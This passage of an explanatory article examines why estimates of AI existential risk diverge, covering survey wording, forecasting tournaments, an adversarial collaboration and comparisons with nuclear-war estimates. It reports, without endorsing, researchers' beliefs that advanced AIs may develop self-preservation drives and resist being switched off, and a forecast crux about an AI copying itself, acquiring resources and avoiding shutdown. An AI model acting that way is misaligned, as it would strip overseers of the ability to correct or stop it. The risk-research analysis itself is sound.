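| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The differences are small, and some are in the opposite direction from what logic requires. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median was twice as high among researchers asked only about loss of control. A specific mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine, and therefore seem more likely. But the medians may exaggerate the effect because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who gave at least 10 percent was only four percentage points higher for the narrower question, which was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

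Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the estimates either. Perhaps most researchers thought the danger would come within a century anyway, or they paid little attention to the date.

The question in the last row assumes that extremely capable machines exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Both differences should raise the answers, but the mean was the lowest of the four. Respondents had to split 100 percent among five outcomes, including three mild ones, which may have left less for the worst. If so, the format affected the answers more than the meaning of the question did.

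Wording had a much bigger effect on when the researchers expected powerful AI. They gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. These forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap shows that experts can give inconsistent answers to closely related questions about AI.

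Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Only 15 percent of the invited researchers responded, and if many others declined for the same reason, its risk estimates are too high. But Grace and colleagues looked for signs that worried people were more likely to respond and found no large effect, and only about 10 percent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

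Little of the newer evidence is comparable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round of the survey, presumably the one behind the 10 percent figure that Globaia cites. Whether that figure is an increase depends on which question was asked, because the 2023 medians were 5 percent for AI advances in general and 10 percent for loss of control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold with a p(doom) of 1 percent or 50 percent.

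More than 4,200 AI researchers answered a University College London survey in the summer of 2024, and their answers give a much more optimistic impression. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9 percent thought the reverse. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, in which 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The same researchers can therefore be reported as hopeful about AI or as fearing extinction.

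### One in fifteen million

The largest effect of question format comes from a public survey that accompanied the XPT. The organizers asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction from AI, to 1 in 30 million. The median estimate for AI extinction was now a hundred times lower than the chance of death by lightning given in the example.

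titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to whatever number they have just seen or have in mind. Anchoring could work in both directions here. "One in X" brings lotteries to mind, while people mostly use percentages for events with a probability between 1 and 100 percent, so a question about percentages may push answers up. The result therefore doesn't show which answer is closer to what people really believe, or whether they had any definite belief to begin with.

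The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples at once. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader suspected that the examples caused most of the difference in answers. He proposed a test pairing percentages with rare events and "1 in X" with common ones, such as a coin landing tails. Another reader expected the format to matter even with few examples.

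The estimates fell enormously between the two surveys, but the median for AI stayed at about the same share of the median for all causes, at 40 percent in the first survey and 50 percent in the second. The public had a fairly stable idea of how AI compared with everything else, despite having no stable idea of how likely extinction was.

Asking for percentages may also have raised expert estimates of AI risk. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of 1,000, their median of 3 percent for AI extinction would become 0.003 percent.

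Nobody seems to have published the same test on experts or superforecasters, though the employee said that the institute was working on a project about low probabilities. In October 2025, Grace and colleagues cited only the experiment on the public and wrote that a similar effect "might apply" to AI researchers. They found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, whereas we would expect lower ones if practice with small probabilities brought the numbers down. But this finding can't replace an experiment, because people who already worry about AI also spend more time thinking about it.

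The response format could help explain the spread within the XPT, even though everyone there used the same one. Many people may believe that AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely. One might write 0.1 percent because it is a very small percentage, while another might think of lottery odds and write 0.00001 percent. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 10,000 without any real disagreement. Some of the spread in the tournament's AI estimates may arise this way, since they were most spread out below the median. But people must also turn "extremely unlikely" into a number for nuclear war, so this can explain the extra spread for AI only if more people regard AI extinction as practically impossible.

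### Where this explanation runs out

Estimates for nuclear war mix different questions just as badly. Aird lists a figure of at least 0.3 percent from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and one of about 0.29 percent from Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster. Todd's figure is the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war in the next century, while Denkenberger's is the share of humanity's future potential lost to nuclear war each year. Over a century, 0.29 percent per year compounds to about 25 percent, more than 80 times Todd's minimum.

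Pandemic estimates also answer different questions. Ord gave about a 3 percent chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and Fodor answered with 0.0002 percent, which is lower by a factor of 15,000. But Fodor was estimating extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. On AI, both estimated existential risk, and their estimates differed by only a factor of 200. Vague questions may therefore make some disagreements about pandemics look larger than they are. They can explain why AI estimates in particular vary so widely only if AI questions are vaguer than the rest.

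For AI, four differences between questions could together change an estimate by a factor of roughly 250 if they all push in the same direction. Christiano's two outcomes differ by a factor of 2.3. Moving the deadline from a decade away to the end of the century multiplies a small constant risk by at most 7.4, and assuming rapid instead of slow progress multiplied the LEAP experts' median by 5. There is no good measurement for causes, so a factor of 3 is a guess. The total could be larger, because a forecaster who expects powerful AI only after 2060 could have a far larger gap between the two deadlines. Still, 250 is far smaller than the factor of five million between Yampolskiy's estimate and Thorstad's.

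Some of the estimates that are furthest apart answer the same question. Soares and Thorstad both estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and Thorstad's figure is nearly four million times lower. The XPT also gave its forecasters identical wording, and their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI still spanned nearly six orders of magnitude.

Better wording would remove much of the confusion among people who say 5, 10 or 50 percent, but it would do little to close the gap between them and people who say one in a million. Even among the higher estimates, who answers can matter more than how the question is worded. In a survey whose respondents were largely junior AI professionals, according to the research group Epoch AI, three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines with human-level abilities would lead to extremely bad outcomes such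 as extinction. Only 38 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a chance of at least 10 percent when asked nearly the same question.

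## Do the estimates fall into two camps?

The estimates mostly don't fall into two camps. Public argument about AI often sounds two-sided, but studies that recruit experts broadly find many whose estimates lie in between. Researchers have assembled two groups of forecasters whose estimates didn't overlap at all, but they selected those forecasters for their disagreement.

### What two camps would look like

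If there were two camps, a chart of everyone's estimates would be bimodal, with two peaks and a dip between them. Researchers' other beliefs would also divide by camp. A researcher's p(doom) would indicate whether she thinks people will always be able to switch AI off, and few researchers would mix beliefs from both camps. Correlated beliefs alone wouldn't show that there are two camps, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't split people into a tall, heavy camp and a short, light one.

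Two groups can also have different averages without producing two peaks. Suppose each group's estimates form a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. The combined chart can have two peaks only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

Conversely, a chart can show two peaks when there are no camps. Seven people might put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100, 1 to 10, 1 to 1, 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Their views are evenly spaced, since each person's odds are ten times the previous person's. As percentages, their estimates are about 0.1, 1, 9, 50, 91, 99 and 99.9. A chart with ten equal bars from 0 to 100 percent would put three people in the lowest bar, three in the highest and one in the middle. They look like two camps only because the percentage scale compresses differences in odds near 0 and 100 percent.

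Round numbers create false peaks too. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, so at least half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less. Another 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, which leaves at most 3 percent of researchers in between. A detailed chart would show a deep dip there, but the people on either side of it would not be rival camps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results suspected that rounding had made the XPT forecasts cluster as well.

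Recruitment can produce the same pattern. A researcher who invites only people with very low or very high estimates will find two peaks, whatever the wider population believes.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) argues that AI experts are split between two distinct worldviews. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

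Some answers tended to go together. People with what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" view expect AI systems to have no goals of their own, think we can always switch them off, and consider warnings of catastrophe overstated. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of these statements, and the average rating in each profession.

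| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
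| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's results show that these beliefs are linked, but they are weak evidence for camps. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some respondents also agreed with statements from both worldviews, which is a sensible position but fits neither camp. The 77 percent who wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and the 43 percent who thought those risks overstated add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

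The widest gaps in the table are between safety researchers and everyone else. There were very few safety researchers, and most came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field worked. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that only seven people answered. Even they barely differed from academics and engineers on self-preservation, the central belief in the "agent" view. The choice of statements may also have strengthened the links, because Field drew them from common objections to AI safety, and someone who finds the whole subject overblown will naturally agree with several of them.

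Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of it. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field suggests that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining their concepts. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for skepticism, skeptics who spent weeks studying the arguments should become more worried.

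### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to that experiment in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organizers chose 11 skeptics from the XPT, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organizers also recruited 11 people concerned about AI whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked for other safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

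The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's views. A moderator joined most calls. The skeptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

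| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

These are estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organizers defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count.

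The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, but little of the change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more only corrected a typing error.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarize the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own list began with the opposite claim, that many things must go wrong in a short time for humanity to go extinct, so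 each group thought the other's future required an unlikely series of events.

### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them, estimating how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

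One of the best cruxes was whether METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

The effect is small because the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave it a chance of around 1 percent, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. For these numbers to be consistent, their estimate must fall slightly, to some value x, if no such finding appears:

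0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.091%

The skeptics, then, would hardly change their estimates in the case they considered 99 percent likely. This is partly arithmetic, since people who put a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe they have more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could be expected to settle much of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

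The organizers asked about each crux separately, so several alarming developments at once might have a much larger effect. The participants, who made these forecasts in the spring of 2023, may also have misjudged how they would react to new information. Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict such reactions.

The developments that would change each group's estimates were mostly different. War between major powers mattered a lot to the concerned participants, perhaps because it could set off a race to build more powerful AI. The skeptics cared more about whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100, and about whether an AI would deliberately sway a democratic election.

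For each group, however, the most informative crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned participants would follow alignment researchers, the skeptics would follow superforecasters, and neither group cared nearly as much about the other's experts. This looks more like two camps than anything in Field's survey, because it shows whom people trust. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likely reason is that when people whose reasoning you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something important, not that participants want to conform.

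### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer on some long-run questions. The skeptics gave a median 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. The skeptics also gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

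Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI and disagree strongly about timing. Timing is probably part of the explanation, but the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as the death of half of humanity or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The outcome matters even with the same deadline. For the death of more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100, the medians were 1 and 32 percent, a ratio of 32 instead of 170. Because the thousand-year question changed both the deadline and the outcome, we can't tell from it how much of the agreement comes from timing.

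The skeptics were not especially optimistic about AI. If powerful AI came into wide use without causing extinction, they expected lower human well-being than the concerned group did. Many skeptics described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one considered a 1 percent risk high.

Rosenberg and colleagues favor two explanations for the disagreement: different expectations about the long run and deeper differences in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

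The evidence for a difference in worldview comes mostly from the researchers' reading of the discussions, and Karger admits that the difference is hard to test with data. One reader objected that a taste for long arguments is only a worldview if people apply it to other subjects too. Another thought the position itself might require long arguments, because someone who predicts a break with all of history has to explain how it would happen, while someone who expects no such break can point to the past.

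### The people in between

The 22 participants can't show whether the wider population has two camps, because the organizers' recruitment rules excluded people with intermediate estimates. The median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, which is too high for the skeptical group. A similar estimate of existential catastrophe would have been too low for the concerned group, so a typical expert would not have qualified for either.

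Even so, the skeptics' highest final estimate, 2 percent, was just below the concerned group's lowest, 2.4 percent. Measured by ratio, that 2 percent estimate was closer to the concerned group's median than to the median of the other skeptics. The skeptics' estimates also spanned a factor of 20,000, though one extremely low answer may account for much of that range.

Estimates for 2100 from the XPT's AI experts show no sign of two peaks. Nearly all lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, and they were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With only 29 experts, a shallow dip between two peaks could go unnoticed, but a clear split would be visible.

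Combining the AI experts' estimates with the superforecasters' probably doesn't produce two peaks either. Their medians, 3 and 0.38 percent, are 0.9 orders of magnitude apart. If both groups' answers formed bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, two peaks would appear only if the standard deviation were below 0.45 orders of magnitude, which would put about two-thirds of each group within a factor of three of its own median. The answers in both groups are much more spread out than that. This is only a rough check, because the real answers don't form neat bell curves, but the gap between the medians is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

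### Pessimism about other risks

XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their views about AI alone don't easily explain this. Some people may be more pessimistic in general, or may think societies are fragile and governments handle emergencies badly.

The correlation could also reflect a real connection between the risks. Someone who expects rapid AI progress might expect AI to help terrorists design pathogens, or to make nuclear war more likely. Karger says the tournament's data can't be used to distinguish this explanation from general pessimism. He would like to ask people how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. If their answers predicted their p(doom), that would point to a general belief about how fragile the world is, since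 AI had nothing to do with the Cold War.

How people express small probabilities may also play a part. If one person writes "one in a million" for anything very unlikely and another writes 0.1 percent, estimates of different risks will be correlated even if neither person is more pessimistic.

General pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' and superforecasters' medians agreed closely on natural causes of extinction. Personality might matter in other ways. The organizers of the adversarial collaboration noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody has tested this. Temperament and habits with numbers also usually vary by degrees, so they would produce a continuous range of estimates rather than two camps.

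### Why months of debate changed few minds

Months of discussion in the XPT brought AI experts and superforecasters only slightly closer together, though more convergence might be expected if people don't belong to fixed camps. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change, which may be due as much to the news as to persuasion.

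Several participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One suggested that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had kept wanting to set up calls. A third, whose teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, said they had spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten most of the reasoning.

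Some people were also unprepared for the disagreement. Peter McCluskey, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see recent AI progress as hype. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing". In some exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would make no progress.

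A bad format can't be the main reason, though, because the adversarial collaboration fixed many of these problems and estimates still barely moved. But its skeptics were probably unusually hard to persuade, since they had already been through the XPT and still put the risk below 1 percent. Better discussions might do more for people with less settled views.

Weak incentives are another possible reason. The XPT's organizers paid for explanations that teammates found useful, but not for the participants' own estimates for 2100, so anyone could ignore a good argument without penalty. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the facts to embarrass them. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's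 long-range forecasts would be.

The extreme long-range forecasts could equally come from a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late and suddenly. The misjudgment of other people's views is stronger evidence, though it could come from spending too much time with people who agree, as McCluskey had. Incentives were just as weak for nuclear war. Weak incentives may help explain why people kept their opinions, but not why those opinions differ more about AI.

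Different starting assumptions explain more. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people who know each other's current estimates and trust each other's rationality can't disagree about a probability if they had the same prior, meaning the probability they held before seeing any evidence. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

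Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.01 percent and another at 3.2 percent, and both think the evidence so far multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. They would end up at about 0.1 and 25 percent, the two groups' medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration. Their estimates would differ 250-fold even though they agreed about all the evidence. The skeptics' history of slow change and the concerned group's history of animal extinctions could easily lead to starting estimates this different. The groups also lacked trust in each other, since neither considered a change of mind among the other side's experts very important.

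Stubborn disagreement is common in other fields too. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as a method in which opponents design a decisive test together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects on various subjects. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The real rate of persuasion may be lower, because the sample left out projects that fell apart. People who argue about AI are at a disadvantage by comparison, because nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

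### Who the camps describe

The public debate divides into two camps more clearly than survey respondents do. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyzes arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast as a contest between "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and a person with a strong, simple view makes a better debate opponent than someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent.

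Two categories are too few even for public figures. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts them into four, according to whether they think AI is controllable with existing methods, controllable with effort, beyond such control, or impossible to align. Hinton's estimate of 10 percent and Amodei's of 25 percent are also hard to classify as either certain doom or no danger.

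The debate does have social groups with their own trusted experts and favorite arguments, and membership affects a person's estimate. But it accounts for little of the spread. In the XPT, the medians of AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, while the 95th-percentile estimate across all participants was 489,000 times the 5th. The gap between expert and superforecaster medians was almost as wide for nuclear extinction, so a split between those groups can't explain why individual estimates are so much further apart for AI.

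## Why would estimates of nuclear war and pandemics lie closer together?

People who estimate the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic can start from wars, crises and epidemics that have already happened. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have to guess at almost every step leading to it, and small disagreements about each step multiply. This explains much of the difference for disasters that resemble past ones, but less for extinction, where nobody has data. Some of the agreement about nuclear war may also come from people repeating the same few numbers.

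### How small disagreements multiply

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. One person gives every step an 80 percent chance, and another gives every step 20 percent:

0.8^6 ≈ 26 percent
0.2^6 ≈ 0.006 percent

Suppose two people estimate the probability of a catastrophe that requires six steps. If one person's estimate is 4 times higher on each step, their estimate for the catastrophe is 4^6, or 4,096, times higher. If historical records settled the probabilities of three steps, both people would use the same figures for those steps, and their estimates for the catastrophe would differ by a factor of only 4^3, or 64.

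The ratio of 4,096 also depends on each person leaning the same way at every step. If people instead toss a coin at each step to choose between 80 and 20 percent, most end up somewhere in the middle, and the 5–95 ratio is 256. If each person tosses one coin and uses the result for all six steps, the ratio is 4,096 again. As titotal points out, multiplying several numbers with independent errors already tends to give answers that range over many orders of magnitude. Shared errors widen the range further, and they are easy to imagine for AI. Someone who thinks institutions are competent may expect companies to test their systems properly, governments to step in when tests go badly, and engineers to regain control if both fail.

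Multiplying probabilities also spreads low estimates further apart than high ones. If three people give each of six steps 95, 50 and 5 percent, their totals are 74 percent, 1.6 percent and 0.0000016 percent. The highest total is 47 times the middle one, but the middle one is a million times the lowest. This happens because no step can be more than 100 percent likely, while a doubter can always give a lower probability. The XPT's estimates of extinction from AI were lopsided in the same way.

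### What the record settles about nuclear war

Several of the steps toward nuclear catastrophe have already happened. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, their armed forces train to use them, and one country has dropped them on cities. Even forecasters who worry little about nuclear war can't give these steps a low probability. Forecasters who worry little about AI can still doubt that people will build a dangerous enough system, that it would seek power, and that it would succeed. This is probably the main reason the lowest AI estimates fall so much further below the median than the lowest nuclear estimates do.

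The absence of nuclear war since 1945 limits how high a plausible estimate can be. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent in each of those 81 years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.9^81, or about 0.02 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year, 92 percent. The record therefore makes 10 percent a year very hard to believe, but we can't use it to choose between 0.1 and 0.001 percent. It may also be misleading, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back on it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calls this an "anthropic shadow".

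Near misses are a reason to raise the lowest estimates. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* describes one from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that became public only in 2002. American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Firing it required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead. Such a close call is hard to reconcile with an estimate of one in ten million a year. But experts can still disagree about whether the incident shows that avoiding war depended on one man's judgment or that the rule requiring three officers to consent worked.

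Analysts can use evidence like this to calculate risk. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of existential and other global risks. Some analysts estimated the risk of nuclear war from the frequency of past events. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four events that could lead from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to war. Every source on AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. The nuclear calculations weren't purely objective either, since Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

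The typical answers in nuclear surveys are fairly close together once they are all expressed as yearly risks. Most of the figures below come from Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
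| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than World War II within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts (XPT) | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters (XPT) | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | Over 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Over 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

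The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 44, but the highest is for a single nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The figures for wars that kill at least 10 million people range only from 0.05 to 0.24 percent. Another group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at a similar 0.35 percent, and thought that figure was about the average yearly risk during the Cold War (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*).

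The 2024 study reports the spread of individual answers as well as the medians. The middle half of the experts gave between 1 and 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 0.15 and 2.3 percent. The top of each range is 15 to 20 times the bottom, a little over one order of magnitude. When the XPT asked about extinction, the answers from the middle half of the superforecasters spanned several orders of magnitude for every risk.

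Experts and superforecasters also largely agreed about how much particular conflicts would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States with at least 500 military deaths would multiply the risk by 3.1, and the median superforecaster said 2.8. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the figures were 2.3 and 1.9. They disagreed more about how likely the fighting between Russia and the United States was. The median expert put it at 5 percent and the median superforecaster at 1.8 percent. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, by contrast, the developments that would change each group's mind were mostly different.

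### Nuclear experts who disagreed

Nuclear estimates have not always been close. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar sent a survey to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years. Of the 82 people who answered this question, six put the chance at or near zero, and nine put it at 50 percent or more. Estimates of the chance within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Scouras calculates a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points and concludes that the experts had no consensus.

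The disagreement looks smaller as a ratio. For the five-year question, half of the answers were between 5 and 50 percent, a factor of ten. Lugar's respondents also thought terrorists were more likely than governments to carry out a nuclear attack, and the long peace between nuclear states is little evidence of whether a terrorist group can buy or build a bomb.

Years without a nuclear attack have made the highest estimates less plausible. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20 percent. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. If the risk had stayed at 20 percent a year, the chance of no such attack in the 19 years since would have been about 1.4 percent, compared with 68 percent at 2 percent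 a year. People who disagree about AI can't learn as much from years without a catastrophe, because many who expect one think it will come only after AI becomes much more capable.

Three workshops in 2024 pose a more serious problem for the idea that data keep nuclear estimates close together. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how 36 experts and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate through five steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of one, and a nuclear strike on a US state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each step to the next and could add shortcuts that skipped steps.

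For one crisis with China, the resulting estimates of a strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. As with AI, multiplying the probabilities of the steps magnifies disagreement. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets one in ten billion. Participants also disagreed about which path was most likely. On average, each put about 70 to 75 percent of the probability on a single path, but the group favored five to eight different paths for every crisis.

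This is a much wider spread than the XPT found for AI, so experts can still disagree enormously about a subject with eighty years of history. The full range overstates the disagreement, because a few tiny answers set its lower end, and the Carnegie Endowment itself doubts that people mean anything different by 10^-10 and 10^-15. The question was also about one particular crisis, whereas most surveys ask about all possible crises over decades. But the higher steps in this chain have no precedent between nuclear-armed states, so the experts had to guess how likely they were, just as people do with the steps toward an AI catastrophe.

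One result does fit the idea that data help. Countries have put their nuclear forces on alert several times, so experts know more about alerts than about nuclear exchanges. Participants' answers implied a chance of about 40 to 45 percent that an alert would come before the crisis had caused 100 deaths, and here the individual estimates were fairly consistent. (Estimates near the middle of the scale also have less room to differ by large ratios, which may account for part of the agreement.)

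### Pandemics on and off the curve

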